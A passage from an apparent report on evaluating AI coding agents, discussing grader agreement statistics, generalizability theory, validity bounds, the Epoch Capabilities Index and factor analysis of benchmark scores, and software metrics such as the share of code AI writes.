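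Each model passes the tests on 60–80% of the refactoring tasks, but the share of solutions that meet all the mandatory rubric items is about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that engineering quality lags behind correctness, which fits what METR's maintainers found.

But some of that gap could come from the scoring rule, because requiring every item to pass compounds small grading errors. Suppose a refactoring task has 14 mandatory items and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the items a patch meets. If these errors are independent, a flawless patch has a 0.98¹⁴, or 75%, chance of passing. At a 5% error rate, the judge would still agree with experts on 95% of a flawless patch's items, but the patch would pass only 49% of the time.

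Random grading errors would also make agents look inconsistent. GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of single attempts but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of the tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the gap to the models. Grading each answer several times would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

Lu and colleagues do not report how often FrontierCode's model judge agrees with the maintainers. They claim an 81% reduction in errors, but their announcement defines it in two ways. In one place it is the reduction in wrong patches accepted, compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another it is the reduction in all misjudged patches, compared with other leading benchmarks. Neither definition covers agreement on individual rubric items.

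Raghavendra and colleagues tested the robustness of their judge and recommend comparing scores only when they come from the same version of the same judge. Doing so prevents a change of judge from looking like a change in ability, but it doesn't remove any bias the judge has. Berndt and colleagues say researchers still need to check whether rubric scores reflect qualities other than correct behaviour.

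A raw percentage of agreement would not be enough, because graders who approve most patches often agree by luck. Suppose that a person and a model judge each decide whether 100 patches meet a criterion:

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person says no | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 80 patches. If the judge had said yes to 90% of the patches at random, the expected agreement would have been 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

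*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.23

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A judge that approved every patch would also agree with the person 80 times, but its kappa would be 0. In SWE-Atlas, models passed about nine in ten of the items that check refactorings for bad habits, so high raw agreement on those items would mean little.

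Kappa also depends on the share of patches that are good. Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, on good and bad patches alike. Its kappa is 0.80 if half of the patches are good, and 0.59 if 90% are. The same judge can therefore pass a fixed kappa threshold on one benchmark and fail it on another. Publishing the full table of verdicts avoids this problem. The table above shows that the judge approved 15 of the 20 patches the person rejected, which would probably matter more to a buyer than the kappa.

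Cohen's kappa suits two fixed graders who sort everything into categories. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives rules for choosing among the alternatives:

| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two fixed graders, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more graders, the same number for each item, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more graders with ordered grades, or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
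| Two fixed graders, continuous scores | Intraclass correlation |

Fleiss' kappa works even if different people grade different items. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can take the distance between grades into account, so 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than 1 and 5. Cohen's weighted kappa does the same for two graders.

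The intraclass correlation is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. In the form Caban recommends, the correlation is below 1 if one grader always gives ten points more than the other, even if both rank all patches identically. His rules are stricter than common practice, since researchers also use intraclass correlations for three or more graders.

Published agreement figures do exist for other evaluations of agents. Caban cites a study by Gurram that compared automatic graders with two people:

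| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Search for an expected piece of text, with either person | 0.049 |
| Three language models together, with people | 0.432 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, with people | 0.567 |
| The two people with each other | 0.835 |

The panel of three models did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, so adding judges doesn't necessarily help. These results come from older models and from tasks that weren't about code quality, so current judges may do better or worse on FrontierCode.

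The text search did badly even though it always grades the same answer the same way. In Caban's example, a search for "Paris" marks as correct an answer that says Paris isn't the capital of France and Madrid is.

Experts don't always agree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had merged. Caban cites a more extreme case, in which three psychiatrists rated language models' answers about mental health and the intraclass correlations for their ratings were between 0.087 and 0.295. He takes this as a sign that nobody had specified the construct well enough. "Maintainable code" might have the same problem. If it does, a model judge that agreed closely with one maintainer would agree poorly with another.

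### How often researchers report agreement

Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, mostly about evaluating AI agents or using language models as judges. He reports that 26 of the 55 (47%) give no chance-corrected statistic. By his own coding the number should be 31, because another five papers give only a raw percentage of agreement.

However, some of these papers had no agreement to report. Five of the 55 contain no study in which anyone rated anything. The 26 also include the papers that introduced SWE-bench, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. These benchmarks score with fixed rules, and Caban himself says that agreement between graders is undefined for such benchmarks because there is no second grader.

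The survey also can't show how common the omission is in the field. Caban picked papers to illustrate different practices, and he defined three of his nine categories by the reporting pattern he expected to find. A random sample might give a very different percentage.

Caban coded all the papers himself, then had three language models from different companies code them independently, each five times. The four coders agreed well on which statistic a paper reports, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834. They agreed less on whether the statistic suited the study, with an alpha of only 0.536, below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban recommends for exploratory work. His broader finding, that the statistic is unsuitable, incomplete or missing in about 80% of the papers, depends on the judgment of suitability, and the individual coders' figures ranged from 61% to 84%.

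Caban also reports that between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave to support their codes couldn't be found anywhere in the papers. This suggests that agreement among language models is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have each read the papers, and no second person checked the codes.

### Splitting the variance among its sources

An agreement coefficient covers only one source of error. An agent's score also depends on which tasks it was given, and a grader may favour one agent's style over another's. Evaluators can estimate how much each source contributes with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed for educational tests. They have several graders score several agents on the same tasks, then split the variance in the scores by source.

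For ranking agents, four parts matter. Agents differ in their average ability (*A*), and some do better on particular tasks (*T*) or with particular graders (*G*). What remains is a residual (*R*). With *n* tasks and *m* graders, the generalizability coefficient is

*A* / (*A* + *T*/*n* + *G*/*m* + *R*/(*nm*)).

It is the share of the variance in average scores that would carry over to new tasks and new graders of the same kind. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the variances are 4 for agents, 12 for agents by task, 2 for agents by grader and 6 for the residual. With 30 tasks and 2 graders, the coefficient is

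4 / (4 + 0.4 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.73.

Other designs give these results:

| Tasks | Graders | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.80 |

Differences between tasks are by far the largest source of error before averaging, but averaging over 30 tasks reduces their variance from 12 to 0.4. The graders' preferences have a variance of only 2, but averaging over two graders reduces it only to 1. Doubling the graders therefore helps more than doubling the tasks, and it requires no new agent runs. With only two graders, no number of tasks can raise the coefficient above 0.80.

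A benchmark with a single model judge can look much more reliable than it is. If its builders repeated the evaluation with 30 new tasks and the same judge, they could not tell the judge's preferences from real differences between agents. The reliability coefficient would be (4 + 2)/(4 + 2 + 0.4 + 0.2), or 0.91, with the same judge, but only 4/(4 + 2 + 0.4 + 0.2), or 0.61, with a new one.

Running the same judge model again doesn't add another grader, because its preferences stay the same. Caban found four papers that took statistics meant for several graders and applied them to repeated runs of one model. He also cites evidence that models favour their own answers and those of related models, and recommends using judge models from at least two companies.

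The coefficient applies to rankings. A strict grader lowers all agents' scores equally, which leaves the ranking intact but could push an agent below a regulator's threshold. A threshold decision needs a second coefficient that also counts differences in grader strictness and task difficulty. Evaluators would also have to run each agent several times on the same task to distinguish a lasting weakness from one unlucky run.

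### Whether validity can be multiplied

Caban also tries to combine errors across a whole evaluation. He considers three stages, in which evaluators generate the tasks, simulate the users an agent talks to, and judge the results. If each stage has a validity between 0 and 1, he proposes that the validity of the evaluation is at most their product:

*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃.

Values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75 multiply to 0.42, so three moderate problems would leave less than half of the "valid signal". Caban calls this a conceptual bound and not a theorem.

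Caban multiplies three factors that aren't shares of the same set of tasks, so it is hard to say what a product of 42% would be a percentage of. Multiplication is correct if, for example, 70% of tasks are sound and the judge grades 75% of the sound ones correctly, because then 52.5% of all tasks are both sound and correctly graded. Caban's *V*₁, however, measures the overlap between the benchmark's tasks and an ideal set, *V*₂ is an intraclass correlation between results with simulated and real users, and *V*₃ is an agreement coefficient such as kappa. Kappa can be negative, and the same judge had a kappa of 0.80 on one mix of patches and 0.59 on another.

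The product is also not a true upper limit. Suppose an ideal benchmark is half Python and half Java, but the actual one has only Python. The overlap is 0.5, so Caban's formula limits validity to at most 0.5. Yet if every agent does equally well in both languages, the Python benchmark gives the same scores as the ideal one. The effect of leaving out a type of task depends on how differently agents perform on it, which the overlap doesn't measure.

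Caban's estimates for real benchmarks have similar problems. He sets *V*₁ for SWE-bench at 0.59 because better tests changed 41% of its leaderboard, but he acknowledges that this is a fault in the grading, not in the choice of tasks. He gives no value of *V*₃ for any of the five configurations he examined, so he can't calculate their products. His general point that errors at different stages add to one another's damage is still plausible, but estimating the size of that damage requires data on how the errors interact.

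*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why even correct results may not combine. In its example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos that a research tool drafts. Multiplying the figures gives 89%, but neither study checked whether the tool finds all the important cases. If it misses an important case in 20% of the memos and the lawyers don't search again, those memos will still be defective.

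Reynolds compares studies by the system they evaluate, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In the legal example, the two studies differ in system, cases and outcome, so the result of one can't be used as the starting point for the other.

Results can fail to combine even when all five match. Suppose that a company tests two coding agents on the same tasks and finds that reviewers catch 90% of all defective patches:

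| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective patches per 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Defective patches that reviewers catch | 6 | 39 |
| Defects left, predicted from the 90% average | 1 | 4 |
| Defects actually left | 4 | 1 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective patches, so the average is correct. But A makes subtle mistakes and B makes obvious ones. A looks better on the benchmark and worse after review. Reynolds gives the general formula

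*P*(*Z* | *B*) = Σ *P*(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) *P*(*D* = *d* | *B*)

where *B* is the benchmark result, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final work. The company has measured how review depends on the draft, *P*(*Z* | *D*), but it needs to know how review depends on the draft and the benchmark result together. The two are the same only if the benchmark result says nothing more about review once the state of the draft is known.

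One can object that this adds little to Kane's method, which already requires evidence for every assumption in an argument. Reynolds accepts that Kane's method can include these assumptions, and presents his contribution as a way to find them when different people have run the studies. Generalizability theory alone doesn't solve the problem, because it estimates how far scores carry over within one study's design.

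Studies can also support the same claim without forming a chain. METR's review and the rubric results from SWE-Atlas both suggest that tests overstate the quality of agents' code, but they involve different models, projects and tasks, so multiplying one gap by the other would be a mistake. A company can avoid relying on a chain of studies by having its own reviewers check an agent's work on its own code.

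### Projects too large to repeat

Some projects are so large that evaluators can try only one or two. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

These authors knew the questions better than almost anyone, and the agents could hardly have memorised unpublished answers. But researchers who have already answered a question may judge another approach against their own, and other experts might have been more lenient. Still, the two rejections show that an agent can complete the engineering in a research project without producing a paper that experts accept.

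The two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent's papers fall short. If 78% of its papers were acceptable, two independent attempts would both fail about 5% of the time, so they can't rule out even a fairly high success rate. The calculation also assumes that the two questions are a random sample of research questions, which is doubtful with so few.

A single success is just as hard to generalize from. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust illustrates the problem. A port is unusually easy to check, because evaluators can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. If agents do most of the work and the new version behaves like the old one, that refutes the claim that agents can never contribute to a project of that size. It doesn't show how often agents would succeed, how much the result depended on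 the people who directed them, or whether the new code will be easy to maintain. Success rates from published cases would also be too high if people seldom write about ports they abandon.

A port also tests only part of engineering ability. The old program defines almost everything the new one should do, whereas in an open-ended task the agent has to decide much of that itself.

More reviewers can make the verdict on one project more reliable, but they add little evidence about the agent's general ability. With the invented variances above, one grader and one project give a coefficient of 4/24, or 0.17. Ten graders raise it only to 0.24, because they all judge the same project. Dividing the project into a hundred parts also helps little, since the parts share a code base and many early decisions. If results on the parts correlate at 0.5, then by the formula for related test-takers they provide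 about as much evidence as two independent tasks. A second, unrelated project of the same size would double that evidence.

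## One ability or several: factor models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks gives evidence from more unrelated tasks than any single project can. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates each AI model's general capability with one number. How well a buyer can judge a model's engineering ability from its ECI score depends on whether that ability is mostly general capability or something separate.

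### How the index links benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They model a score as

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* the benchmark's slope. As in the Rasch model, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, but the curve describes a whole benchmark instead of one task, and each benchmark has its own slope. The slope is steep if the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, because models then go quickly from solving few of them to solving most.

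Since few models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues link benchmarks through the models tested on more than one. In a hypothetical example, benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1, and X has a difficulty of 0. Model M scores 73% on X, which implies a capability of 1. M scores 27% on Y, so Y must have a difficulty of 2. Model N, tested only on Y, scores 50%, so its capability is 2, and the formula predicts a score of 88% on X.

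This works only if M is equally good at both kinds of task. If M's developers had trained it specially for Y and it scored 50% there, Y's estimated difficulty and N's estimated capability would both fall to 1. Such errors matter less when many models have scores on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They used no information about release dates or computing power.

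The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, which doesn't give the number of engineering benchmarks among them. Nobody assigns weights by hand. In the current statistical model, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a score affects a model's estimated capability more if the benchmark has a steep slope and little noise, and if the score is far from 0% and 100%. The weight is roughly proportional to

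*α*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*s*²

where *p* is the expected score and *s* the benchmark's noise. For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, has a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. If they were equally noisy, the ARC-AGI score would have about seven times the weight for a model at that level. For a model at 162 the weights would be almost equal, because such a model solves nearly all of ARC-AGI. Engineering benchmarks therefore have no fixed share of the index. Their influence depends on the model and on which benchmarks it has taken.

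### Reading the points

The formula alone doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to all capabilities and difficulties leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark of language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

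The ECI is therefore an interval scale. Ratios between capabilities are not meaningful, because they depend on the units. The ratio of GPT-5 at a high setting to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.46 in the original units (2.65 to 1.81) and is 1.15 in the present ones. But a difference of 10 points is half the distance between the two anchor models, and would still be half if the units changed. A gain of 5 points also multiplies a model's predicted odds by 2.9 on ARC-AGI and by 1.5 on WeirdML, wherever on the scale the model starts.

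The equal steps on the index's scale depend on the choice of curve. If we stretched the upper half of the scale and bent every benchmark's curve to match, the predictions would stay the same, but gains that now score as equal would no longer do so. *General capability*, a forum post, raises this objection by comparing the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

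These are some of the models that led the index when they came out, with Epoch AI's 90% intervals:

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
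| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models released by the end of July 2026, the top four scored within 1.5 points of each other. Each score has an interval about 6 points wide, so the order of the four is uncertain.

The formula implies that a model with a higher ECI should do better on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't really capture all of a model's capabilities, and that they chose to use one for simplicity. ECI predicts scores fairly well, with an average *R*² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

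### What psychologists infer from correlated tests

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test. The argument for a single ability behind IQ scores goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributed to performance in all of them.

Factor analysis makes this idea precise. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test *i* is

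*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ

where *f* is the person's level on the factor, *λ*ᵢ the test's loading and *e*ᵢ an error specific to that test. If the errors are unrelated, two tests correlate only because both depend on *f*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

Data can refute a one-factor model. Suppose that two coding tests correlate at 0.80, as do two maths tests, and every coding test correlates at 0.50 with every maths test. If there were only one factor, the product of the two within-subject correlations would equal the product of two between-subject correlations that cover the same four tests, because both products contain all four loadings. The products are actually 0.64 and 0.25, so one factor can't explain the results. A coding factor and a maths factor that correlate at 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, fit exactly. The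 high correlations within each subject are convergent evidence, and the lower ones between subjects are discriminant evidence.

Psychologists often place a general factor above such narrower ones. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, for instance, has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Freiesleben notes that most psychologists accept that a general factor describes the correlations well, but they disagree about whether it is real.

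*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two studies that found similar patterns in language models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from the results of 29 models, but the fit was poor. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found one factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They named it "Artificial General Ability".

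### Why correlations between AI scores are weaker evidence

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Psychologists who test children's intelligence avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Studies of AI models usually combine small and large models, or old and new ones. Larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so even two unrelated abilities will correlate strongly in these studies.

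A partial correlation removes the part that a third variable can explain. For two benchmarks and a measure of scale *s*, it is

*r*₁₂.ₛ = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ₛ*r*₂ₛ) / √((1 − *r*₁ₛ²)(1 − *r*₂ₛ²)).

Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 with each other and that each correlates at 0.92 with scale. The partial correlation is

(0.90 − 0.92²)/(1 − 0.92²) = 0.0536/0.1536 = 0.35.

Before the correction, the benchmarks share 81% of their variance. Among models of equal scale, they share about 12%. The result is also sensitive to small errors:

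| Correlation of each benchmark with scale | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 0.94 | 0.14 |

With 30 independent models, the 95% interval for the middle row would run from about −0.02 to 0.63, so the benchmarks might share nothing beyond scale.

Correcting for age or scale removes some real ability, since older children do know more words and a larger model may be a better engineer because it is larger. The correction is therefore unsuitable for measuring how capable a model is, but it helps when testing whether two benchmarks measure one ability or two, because scores on both would rise with scale in either case.

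The same caution applies to the best-known check on the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85 for models left out of the fit. This is encouraging, since the median for individual benchmarks was 0.62. But both measures rise with release date, so two different abilities that improved over the same years could also produce a high *R*².

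### Separating size from ability

Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size, and built a "structured capabilities model" to test this. In this model, size influences a set of latent abilities, and these abilities influence the scores. In simplified form,

ability = *w* log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain

score = a weighted sum of abilities + error specific to the test.

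Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside an AI model. An ordinary factor model includes the second equation but not size. Observational scaling laws, an earlier approach from computer science, use principal component analysis to compress test scores into a few numbers and relate those to scale. This method has no separate term for error, so one test's confusing instructions can affect the ability estimates. Kearns's model treats such quirks as part of that test's own error.

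Kearns also converted the scores to log-odds, after allowing for guessing, because scores can't rise in a straight line once they approach 100%.

Kearns used data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which tested open models under uniform conditions. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 groups of multiple-choice questions on topics such as logical formulas, sarcasm and the order of events. The models did not work as agents, and none of the questions involved changing a code base.

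The average correlation between tests was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Size therefore explains less of the overlap in these data than in the example with correlations of 0.92. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale. It explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in the individual tests, and it doesn't reflect how much data a model trained on or how well its developers refined it afterwards. Related models also tend to be similar for reasons other than size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 could come from a general ability, from these other influences or from both.

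Kearns fitted several versions with five factors each. The error measure in this table, RMSEA, should be below 0.10 for an acceptable fit and below about 0.06 for an excellent one:

| Version | RMSEA | Share of common variance in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | 0.088 | 72% |
| With log-odds | 0.062 | 41% |
| With log-odds and size (Kearns's model) | 0.068 | 41% |

The table doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that including size shows the dominant factor is an illusion. That factor had already disappeared when Kearns converted the scores to log-odds, before adding size to the model. Adding size made the fit slightly worse by this measure, but it improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). Size therefore helps explain the scores, but that doesn't make the general factor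 a proxy for size. The three main factors in Kearns's model all rise with size, and a psychologist could still put a general factor above them.

Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predicted results on a test left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tests, Kearns fitted the prediction to the weaker 80% of results and checked it on the best 20%. The average squared errors, in log-odds, were 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. Kearns's model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tests. But one test, on the order of events, accounts for about 70% of the average improvement, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64).

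Allowing several abilities can also make results less stable. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, describes an informal version of the index with four dimensions. In four of ten runs, the program reached a different solution, which shifted the predicted dates for AI overtaking some groups of people by months or years.

### Should theory come before the benchmark?

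Kearns let the data determine the factors and then interpreted them, whereas Freiesleben wants researchers to begin with a theory. They would specify how an ability relates to narrow tasks and to other abilities, then build a benchmark for each task. They would then test many models and compare the correlations between benchmark scores with those the theory predicts. Where the two conflict, they would revise the benchmarks or the theory. In his example, researchers expect reasoning to correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

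This follows Cronbach and Meehl's network account. Freiesleben prefers it to Borsboom's causal account, which he thinks demands too much while researchers can trace only narrow behaviours of language models to the models' inner workings. He also considers two ways to defend the causal account without tracing more behaviours. Its supporters could say that benchmarks measure no ability until someone finds the cause, but Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive because talk of capabilities helps people predict what models will do. Or they could equate an ability with the behaviour itself. But success at one kind of task doesn't cause success at another, so this would leave only a network of correlations, much like Cronbach and Meehl's.

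Borsboom's best reply is that correlations are not enough, however large they are. In AI models, scale alone could produce many of the correlations a network predicts. But researchers can also run experiments on models that they couldn't run on people. They could train two copies of a model, give one extra practice in engineering, and see which scores rise. If its scores rose on new engineering tasks but not on unrelated ones, that would be evidence of a cause even if nobody knew the internal mechanism.

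Freiesleben answers that agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition, because real causes would produce correlations. But differences in scale can also make a correct prediction appear to fail. Reasoning and emotional intelligence may be unrelated among people, yet scores on both would probably rise with model size, so they would correlate across models even if both benchmarks were sound. Such predictions should therefore be limited to models of similar scale and date.

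Freiesleben objects that Kane explains how to defend an interpretation but says little about what an ability is. He adds that Kane himself expected theoretical constructs to need a network. A defender of Kane can reply that many claims about engineering aren't about theoretical constructs. For example, a company doesn't need a theory of engineering ability to observe what share of its bug reports an agent fixes.

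The network account has a practical advantage with AI, because a language model can take as many tests as researchers can pay for, while psychologists can rarely persuade the same people to take dozens. Developing the theory is harder, because software engineering has nothing as well tested as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to start from.

### What would show a distinct engineering ability

To show that engineering is a separate ability, researchers would need several measures of it and several of something else, such as mathematics. They should also use different kinds of grader for each. Psychologists call this design a multitrait-multimethod matrix. With invented numbers, the partial correlations among models of similar scale and date might look like this:

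| | Engineering, test suite | Engineering, human reviewers | Maths, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, human reviewers | 0.60 | | |
| Maths, answer key | 0.30 | 0.25 | |
| Maths, human reviewers | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The two engineering measures correlate at 0.60 even though people grade one and a program grades the other, which is convergent evidence that they measure the same ability. Engineering and maths scores correlate less, even when the same kind of grader scores both (0.35 for people, 0.30 for programs), which is discriminant evidence that the two abilities differ. If the engineering test suite's scores instead correlated at 0.60 with maths scores from the answer key and at 0.30 with human reviewers' engineering scores, they would mostly reflect skill at satisfying automatic graders.

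With about 55 independent models, the study would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference between correlations of 0.60 and 0.30 at the usual 5% level. It would need many more in practice, because models from the same family resemble one another. All models should use the same harness, or the study should vary the harness separately. Researchers should also state the expected pattern in advance, since anyone who looks at enough benchmarks will find a cluster somewhere. The engineering scores should also predict an outcome such as maintainers' merge decisions better than general capability does.

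Kearns, Epoch AI, and Berndt and colleagues have not run such a test for engineering. The closest evidence comes from a software engineering version of the ECI, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. This version keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates each model's capability from engineering benchmarks alone. A model needs scores on at least two of them. A model that scores 160 on this index and 155 on the general one does as well at engineering as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

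Comparing the two scores removes much of the effect of scale and date on both. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have scored above their general level on engineering in most generations, and below it on maths. The gap in maths may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern on single benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

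If models had a single general ability, such differences should be random, so a consistent pattern suggests something specific to engineering. But Anthropic may train its models more on tasks like those in the benchmarks, and a lasting advantage from such training would look the same whether or not it carried over to other engineering work. Ho and colleagues call their result weak evidence. The engineering index also can't show whether engineering has improved faster than other abilities, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on every version of the scale.

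The convergent evidence is even weaker. SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's time horizons poorly, even though most of METR's tasks involve software. When Ho and colleagues tested the predictions on models left out of the fit, *R*² was negative, meaning that the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. Few models had both results, and most SWE-bench tasks are short, so this doesn't show that SWE-bench and METR's tasks measure different abilities. But the general index, which draws on many benchmarks unrelated to engineering, predicted METR's time horizons much better.

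## Lines of code, pull requests and speed-ups as measures of AI engineering

A company that uses coding agents can count what its developers produce with them, such as lines of code, pull requests and releases. These counts come from real work, so nobody has to extrapolate from a test to the job. But they are useful only if they track the engineering the company cares about, and software engineers have long had trouble finding metrics that do.

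### What software engineers learned from their own metrics

Cyclomatic complexity equals the number of yes-or-no decisions in a piece of code, plus one. It fails the representation condition for complexity. For example, a function that finds a month's name through twelve plain branches scores 13. Replacing the branches with a table of month names lowers the score to 1, even though the original function was already easy to read.

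Tempero and Ralph observe that developers rarely use such metrics for practical decisions, such as whether to restructure a class. They argue that anyone who proposes a metric should name the construct of interest and the attribute the metric actually measures, and explain why the two should be related.

Some metrics seem too simple to need such an argument. Under IEEE Standard 1061, which covers software quality metrics, a metric is "direct" if it doesn't depend on a measure of any other attribute. Engineers may presume that direct metrics are valid and use them to validate other metrics. The standard's example is mean time to failure, as a direct measure of reliability. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, took this example apart word by word:

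| Word | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Whose experience counts | A word processor rarely fails for a professional secretary but often fails for an occasional typist. The average describes neither. |
| Time | Which clock to use | Two weeks without a failure is 140 minutes of use for someone who works ten minutes a day, and 336 hours for someone who runs the program all the time. |
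| To | Where to start counting | A program may fail soon after a person first uses it, but seldom once that person knows its quirks. |
| Failure | Which events count | A crash presumably counts, but a missing comma in a help message may not. |

Even a written specification may not settle what counts as a failure. In a 1981 word processor, the command LS scrolled by sentences and DL deleted a line, but DS deleted the whole screen, and there was no undo. The program did exactly what its manual described, but some users typed DS to delete a sentence and lost hours of work.

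If an engineer holds the users, the clock and the definition of failure constant, the result measures the program's reliability only under those conditions. Kaner and Bond conclude that every metric needs validation, including lines of code and months worked. Many months of work might reflect a lot of effort, a difficult project or a slow programmer.

### Ten questions for a company's figures

Kaner and Bond list ten questions to ask of any metric. Google and Anthropic both publish the share of their code that AI writes, and the questions show how much such a figure leaves open:

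| Question | Answer for the share of code that AI writes |
|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | It might be to inform investors or to plan work. The more depends on the figure, the more validation it needs. |
| What is the scope? | A figure for a whole company mixes prototypes with critical systems. |
| Which attribute do we want to measure? | Possibly AI's contribution to engineering, possibly the gain in productivity. |
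| What is that attribute's natural scale? | Unknown for AI's contribution. |
| How much does the attribute itself vary? | AI may contribute a lot to one project and little to the next. |
| What are the metric and the instrument? | A count of lines or changes, based on usage logs or labels. |
| What is the metric's scale? | A ratio scale for the share itself, since 80% is twice 40%. |
| How much do the readings vary? | They change with the rules for edited suggestions and automatically generated files. |
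| How is the attribute related to the metric? | Only loosely, because one line may settle a hard design problem and a thousand may be routine. |
| What are the side effects? | Developers may accept longer code, or use AI where it doesn't help. |

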